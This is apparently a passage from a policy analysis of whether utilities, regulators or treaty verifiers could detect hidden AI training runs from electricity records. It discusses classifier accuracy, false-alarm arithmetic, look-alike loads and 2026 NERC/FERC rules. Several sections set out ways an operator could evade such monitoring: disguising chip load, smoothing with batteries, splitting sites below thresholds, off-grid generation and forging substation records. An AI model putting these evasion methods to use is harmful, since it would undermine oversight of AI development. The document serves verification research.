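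The researchers then tried to defeat the classifier with 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the chip, mixing in inference or imitating a mining program. When they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the remaining one, it averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier. Five of the 20 families brought detection below 90 percent. The runs used at most eight GPUs, and the method assumes the hardware stops the operator from falsifying the readings.

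No utility has this data. At best, a utility records only one of the nine measurements, power, summed over all the chips and the cooling equipment. Unlike a single chip's record, that sum shows whether thousands of chips change their power in step. The 98.2 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of a utility's classifier, which could be higher or lower.

### Why most alarms would be false

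In an invented example, a utility has 500 large industrial connections, one of which supplies a hidden training run. Its test flags a training site 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. On average, the test would raise 0.95 true alarms and about 10 false ones (499 × 0.02), so only about 9 percent of alarms would be true. Rahman and Tajdari had direct access to the chips and still had a higher false alarm rate, 3.06 percent. At that rate, and with their 98.9 percent detection rate, about 6 percent of alarms would be true.

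Their study reports that about 97 percent of its alarms were correct. The difference arises because 62 percent of its runs were training, compared with 0.2 percent of the connections in this example.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 499 sites | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 90% |

Improving the detection rate hardly matters, because the share in the first row would still be 9 percent even if the test detected the hidden site every time.

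A second test on the flagged sites can help a good deal. Suppose the utility installs a fast recorder at each of the eleven or so sites, and this test confirms 90 percent of real training sites and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the others. Then about 63 percent of the confirmed sites would be real training sites. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If the first test had flagged mostly bitcoin mines and the second also mistook half of them for training, the share would be about 15 percent.

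The utility can also test only the sites that have recently changed owner or shut down their old process. Suppose 20 of the 500 connections have done so in the last few years, and the hidden site is among them. The original test would then give about 0.4 false alarms, and about 71 percent of its alarms would be true. The utility already has the information it needs to do this, but it would miss an operator who kept the old plant running as cover.

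### What else could be mistaken for training

**Cryptocurrency mining.** Mining machines work independently, so a mine has no reason to swing in step every second or two, and a fast recorder should separate it from unsmoothed training. The two can look the same in billing data, since both are flat, can stop for hours and can return immediately. A mine usually stops when electricity is expensive or when a grid operator pays it to, while training jobs end for other reasons, so an analyst could compare the gaps with the price record. Voltage dips don't separate the two well, because some mines have also reduced their load during ordinary faults (NERC, 2026). The mining model that Alalem Albustami and colleagues tested had no batteries, so its machines stopped when protection disconnected them, but a stopped mine and a data center running on batteries both look like missing load to the grid.

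An inference center matches a training center in its cooling, backup supplies and the way it grows. Training's iteration rhythm and inference's daily cycle of user demand still separate them, but smoothing weakens the rhythm, and a busy inference center may barely show the daily cycle. Training and inference are the hardest pair to tell apart from outside, and a site can switch between them without changing any equipment.

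The owner of a 100 MW smelter with two equal potlines could close one and fill its hall with 50 MW of chips. The other potline would still produce real anode effects, and a real smelter operator would still answer the utility's calls. If a training job ended, the site's load would drop by about 30 MW, to around 70 MW. An ordinary smelter could not hold such a drop for eight hours, but one with heat exchangers like those at TRIMET's Essen plant can run 25 percent below normal for two days, and this drop would be only a little deeper. A billing analyst who knew of such equipment might accept the record as a smelter selling flexibility. A fast recorder would still pick up unsmoothed 20 MW swings from the chips, because they would be far larger than the potline's own fluctuations.

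Genuine smelters can cause false alarms. Closing a potline changes the load abruptly, which looks like a change of use, and a smelter that follows a grid operator's signal every few seconds may show regular steps in its load. An engineer can check these steps against the grid operator's log of signals.

An old industrial site may house a warehouse, a foundry and a data hall on the same substation. Ghosh and colleagues found that the largest consumer tends to shape the load that a transformer records, so a 20 MW training run would have little effect on the hourly pattern of a 100 MW site. Without smoothing, the run's power draw could still oscillate at 0.5 Hz with an amplitude of up to 5 MW, which a synchrophasor unit would easily detect. Meters on the individual feeders inside the site would help, if the utility owns them. Hiding a run this way would also slow it down, since a run the size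 of GPT-4's, which takes about three weeks at 100 MW, would take about 15 weeks at 20 MW.

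## Who sees the records and what they could do with them

The features in the previous section identify a training run only if someone looks for them, and utility engineers have other work. For a government to learn of a hidden run from its electricity use, instruments would have to record the load, and people would have to review the record, ask the customer about it, and tell someone outside the utility.

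### From the meter to an outsider

Utilities almost always have at least the 15-minute totals, because they need them for billing. But many connections lack a fast recorder, and where one exists, its buffer may overwrite the data before a training run ends.

Review usually stops once the load is within its limits, but a 100 MW customer gets more attention. Utilities assign account managers to their largest customers and forecast each of those loads individually, so someone would probably notice if a steelworks' load suddenly went flat. There would be little to notice if AI training replaced a smelter, because the load would be flat both before and after.

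An account manager who does notice can phone the customer, who can offer any explanation that fits the record, such as a bitcoin mine or a new furnace with continuous charging. The utility has few ways to check, since even at Hawesville its staff may not enter the data center itself. It also has little reason to press, because at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour a 100 MW site that averages 90 MW pays about $39 million a year, and a small utility that has just lost its smelter may badly need the money.

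Utility staff who suspected AI training would rarely report it outside the company. Training a model is legal in the United States, so an engineer would have no crime to report, and sharing a customer's data could break a contract or a privacy rule. Industrial load records are also commercially sensitive. Electricity is one of the largest costs of making aluminum, so a competitor could use a smelter's meter data to estimate its output and costs.

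Published statistics don't help much either. Regulators in Illinois and Colorado have used a "15/15 rule", which lets a utility release combined data only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them uses more than 15 percent of the total. A 100 MW site could therefore appear only in a total of 667 MW or more.

Investigators can get one customer's records with a subpoena or a court order, but they need a reason to name that customer. American courts have been warier of searches that cover many customers. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the Constitution when it read household meters every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable but warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police might change its answer. Looking for training runs would require both shorter intervals and easier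 access. The case concerned homes, however, and businesses have weaker privacy rights.

### Hidden loads that utilities and police have found

American police have long used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps draw a lot of power. In the case that became *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents already suspected an Oregon man from other evidence, and his electricity bills supported their suspicion. They also scanned his house with a thermal camera, and the Supreme Court ruled that the scan was a search and needed a warrant.

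Sacramento's publicly owned utility, by contrast, searched its records for suspects. For about a decade it gave police lists of homes that used unusually large amounts of electricity, more than 33,000 tips in total, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that helped bring a lawsuit against the practice. Deputies visited one person who used a lot of power because a spinal injury required an electric wheelchair and special heating and cooling. This is the kind of false alarm that the earlier arithmetic predicts for a single usage threshold. A California court ruled in 2025 that the program broke the state's privacy law.

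Illegal bitcoin mines are closer to a hidden data center. Malaysia's government counted nearly 14,000 premises where miners had stolen electricity between 2020 and 2025. Miners who steal power usually wire around the meter. To find them, a utility can measure the energy that enters a neighborhood transformer and subtract what the customers' meters record. A large gap shows that someone on that transformer is taking power without paying. The method can't find a training run whose owner pays the bill, because no energy is missing.

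Other cryptocurrency mines have been found without metering data. In 2021 police in Sandwell, England, raided an industrial unit after they noticed frequent visitors and ventilation ducts, and a drone detected a lot of heat. They expected to find cannabis but found about 100 mining machines. The local network company then confirmed that the occupants had bypassed the meter.

Investigators can misidentify a computing load even after searching the premises. Ukraine's security service announced in 2021 that it had closed a cryptocurrency mine of about 3,800 game consoles in Vinnytsia. The newspaper *Delo* later reported that the consoles were instead earning virtual currency in a football game.

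Governments have also tried to get this information directly from operators. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered commercial cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Even though these companies operated openly, the industry sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

### The 2026 alert

American grid authorities have since begun to ask what large computing sites do, because they want to keep the grid stable. NERC sent *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the 4 May alert that asked utilities for fault recorders, to the companies that plan, own and operate the transmission grid. It is a Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious level, which it rarely uses, according to *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

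Under one of the seven "Essential Actions" in NERC's alert, grid planners should collect information on what each computing facility will be used for, such as traditional computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. A site with several uses may have to give a percentage for each. NERC wants this information for grid simulations, where a planner may need a separate set of model data for each use.

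NERC also wants planners to widen the definition of a "qualified change", a change at a site that triggers new reliability studies. The definition would cover growth of a computing load, new settings or equipment, and "repurposing" for a significantly different application. Its example of repurposing is a data warehouse or crypto mine that becomes an AI training facility.

Under the action on recorders, transmission owners should install recorders at computing sites or get access to the customer's own. Owners may decide with the regional coordinator which sites get one. They should give the data to planners, regional coordinators and NERC when those bodies need it to analyze a disturbance.

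None of these actions is mandatory, and NERC can't penalize a company for ignoring them. But recipients had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer its 33 questions (Morgan Lewis's count) by 3 August. The questions cover how much work each action would take, whether the company already does it and, if not, when it plans to start. None is about a particular customer, and NERC passes the answers to the federal regulator only in anonymized form.

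The alert concerns loads the utility knows are computational. A smelter that becomes a training center doesn't fit the wording on repurposing, because the site had no computing load to repurpose. NERC accepts that a company may not find the actions useful if it has no such load and expects none within two years, although it wants companies to prepare if they could feasibly receive a request for such load. A utility that believes it serves an aluminum plant would have no reason to ask that customer about AI.

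The questions about use could still matter at a declared site. If an operator declares an inference center but the new recorder shows a 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 Hz, the planner's simulation would no longer match the measured load. An engineer would then have a technical reason to ask the operator to explain, and the operator would have to defend its written statement.

### Rules that would bind

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, now requires NERC to carry out part of its program. In its 16 July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC told NERC to file standards for computational loads by the end of the year and to develop criteria for registering the companies behind them. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability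 Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

Registration is the larger change. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that the rules had until now treated computing sites mainly as ordinary customers, and that the order makes it possible to hold the sites themselves accountable. In August NERC (2026) proposed two new kinds of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator.

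The size threshold has since risen. When NERC issued the May alert, its draft criteria would have registered sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that by October the proposed standards covered only sites of at least 50 MW at 100 kilovolts or more. If an operator split a 100 MW installation into three equal sites, each would be about 33 MW, which is above the draft size threshold but below the October one.

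NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM (2026) wants to apply the ride-through standards it had been considering to computing loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting, and existing sites would have at least a year from the proposed start date of 16 January 2027 to comply. PJM also plans to develop ramp-rate limits for these loads. Like Southern Company's caps on power swings, such limits would give the grid operator a reason to keep high-speed recordings of the load.

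PJM made a second filing on the same day. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a registry of large loads, which PJM defines as 50 MW or more at a single location, so it should include smelters and steelworks. The registry would set a baseline for each site's current service, and PJM would study any request for new or increased service. AI chips that stayed within the old smelter's 100 MW would require no such request, so PJM would have no reason to study the site even though it was in the registry.

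Registering computing sites could help indirectly. If utilities had a complete list of them, an analyst could set those sites aside and concentrate on the remaining connections, where a load pattern typical of AI training would be much harder to explain.

### Power data in AI verification proposals

Researchers who design international agreements to limit AI development have a stronger interest in these records than utilities do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that five would use power monitoring to detect hidden sites. The five include *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

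In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) rely on satellites, aircraft, signals intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews to find hidden sites. They reserve power measurements for declared sites, where instruments near the chips can help check what the chips are doing. Measuring near the chips avoids the problems caused by cooling plant, a host furnace and missing recorders, but it works only at sites that inspectors already know about.

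The proposals also differ on how much access power monitoring needs. Wasil and colleagues group it with methods that require little or no access from the suspected country. Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement, which is correct for meter records. Outsiders can see power lines and substations in satellite images, but they can only use them to estimate how much power a site could draw, not how much it is using.

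Koopmanschap and Barten look for a high, continuous, flat load that varies little between day and night. A potline fits that description as well as a data center does, and they list smelters among the look-alikes, along with chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. They also cite a government count of 137 American crypto mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They conclude that the size of a load does not identify it as AI. They don't consider the rhythm of training iterations, so their conclusion applies to billing data and leaves open what a fast recorder could add.

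Their ratings of power monitoring depend on the size of the site, which they measure in the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing capacity:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate load | Nobody hides the site | The operator hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Works | Works in part |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Works in part | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Works in part | Fails |
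| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fails | Fails |

The 100 MW site is in the top row, where the method is most likely to work. At the other extreme, one draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as a few homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power data with satellite images, since a site that looks ordinary from above might still draw too much electricity. They treat the two methods as independent, but an old industrial site makes both less effective. A data center stands out in images because it has cooling towers beside a building that seems too small to need them. A steelworks could hide this because it has very large halls and often already has cooling towers. A smelter would hide a data center less well, because air flowing through roof vents usually cools its potline halls, so rows of new chillers would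 look out of place.

Chip records could also help show how much AI computing might be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. At roughly a kilowatt each, those million chips could fill ten hidden 100 MW sites.

### A utility that will not cooperate

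If the state owns the utility and is itself behind the training run, the instruments would probably keep recording, because engineers need them to protect the network, but nobody outside would get the data. An international agreement could require the state to hand the data over, but the state could falsify it.

To convincingly remove a 40 MW swing from one site's record, the state would have to make consistent changes to time-stamped records at several substations, because the current that leaves a substation has to match what arrives at the far end of each line, and power stations respond to large swings. Inspectors would catch a careless forgery only if they asked for the records from all of those substations.

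A privately owned utility that protects its customer has less control. It could stay silent about what the customer does, but it could hardly hide a 100 MW load, because the regional market has to account for the energy delivered at each large connection.

An outsider might also detect the rhythm without the utility's help. Generators on a connected grid speed up slightly when load falls and slow down when it rises, which changes the frequency everywhere on that grid. FNET/GridEye, a research network based at the University of Tennessee, measures this frequency from ordinary wall outlets. If the whole grid moves together, a load that swings at frequency f with amplitude A changes the grid's frequency by

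f₀ × A / (4π × f × E)

where f₀ is 60 Hz and E is the kinetic energy stored in the rotating generators. Take the unsmoothed site, with an amplitude of 25 MW at 0.5 Hz. On a very large grid, with 500 gigawatts of generators that each store four seconds' worth of output, the frequency would move by 0.12 millihertz. On a national grid with 20 gigawatts, it would move by 3 millihertz.

If a recorder takes ten readings a second that vary randomly by 1 millihertz, ten minutes of data has background noise of about 0.02 millihertz at each frequency, which both signals exceed. But the grid's own oscillations near 0.5 Hz could hide the weaker signal, and a faulty generator control can produce a similar steady oscillation. A frequency record also doesn't show where the load is, so analysts would have to compare the strength and timing of the oscillation at many places.

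Smoothing the load with a power floor and rack batteries would quickly defeat this method. It would reduce the amplitude to 0.2 MW, which would move the frequency by only 0.02 millihertz even on the smaller grid, no more than the background.

### On-site generation

Koopmanschap and Barten consider power monitoring fairly easy to evade at any scale, because an operator can generate electricity off the grid. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make off-grid power look normal. A site with no grid connection would leave no record with any electric utility.

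An off-grid site would also have to manage its power swings alone. Gas turbines respond far too slowly to follow the swings from unsmoothed chips, so the operator would need batteries or power floors to keep running. At 40 percent efficiency, generating a steady 100 MW takes about 20 million cubic feet of natural gas a day. The gas company would meter that, but gas flow changes far too slowly to show individual training iterations, and the company's customer records are confidential too. Exhaust heat would be visible from above, and in the United States a plant of this size needs an air-pollution permit.

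Running generators alongside the grid connection hides less of the load's pattern. Suppose the chips and cooling swing between 60 and 100 MW every two seconds, and on-site turbines supply a constant 75 MW. The billing meter would record an average of only 5 MW, but the connection would alternate between taking 25 MW from the grid and sending 15 MW back. A synchrophasor unit would record that 40 MW swing. Sending power back can also trip protective equipment, so the utility would probably call the customer within days.

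The main reason to choose a smelter site is its grid connection, which an operator who can generate all its own power has little need for. The exception is a smelter that already has a power station, as Warrick did when the grid operator saw none of its 540 MW peak load. Chips at such a plant could train AI models behind a grid connection that had shown almost no load for years.
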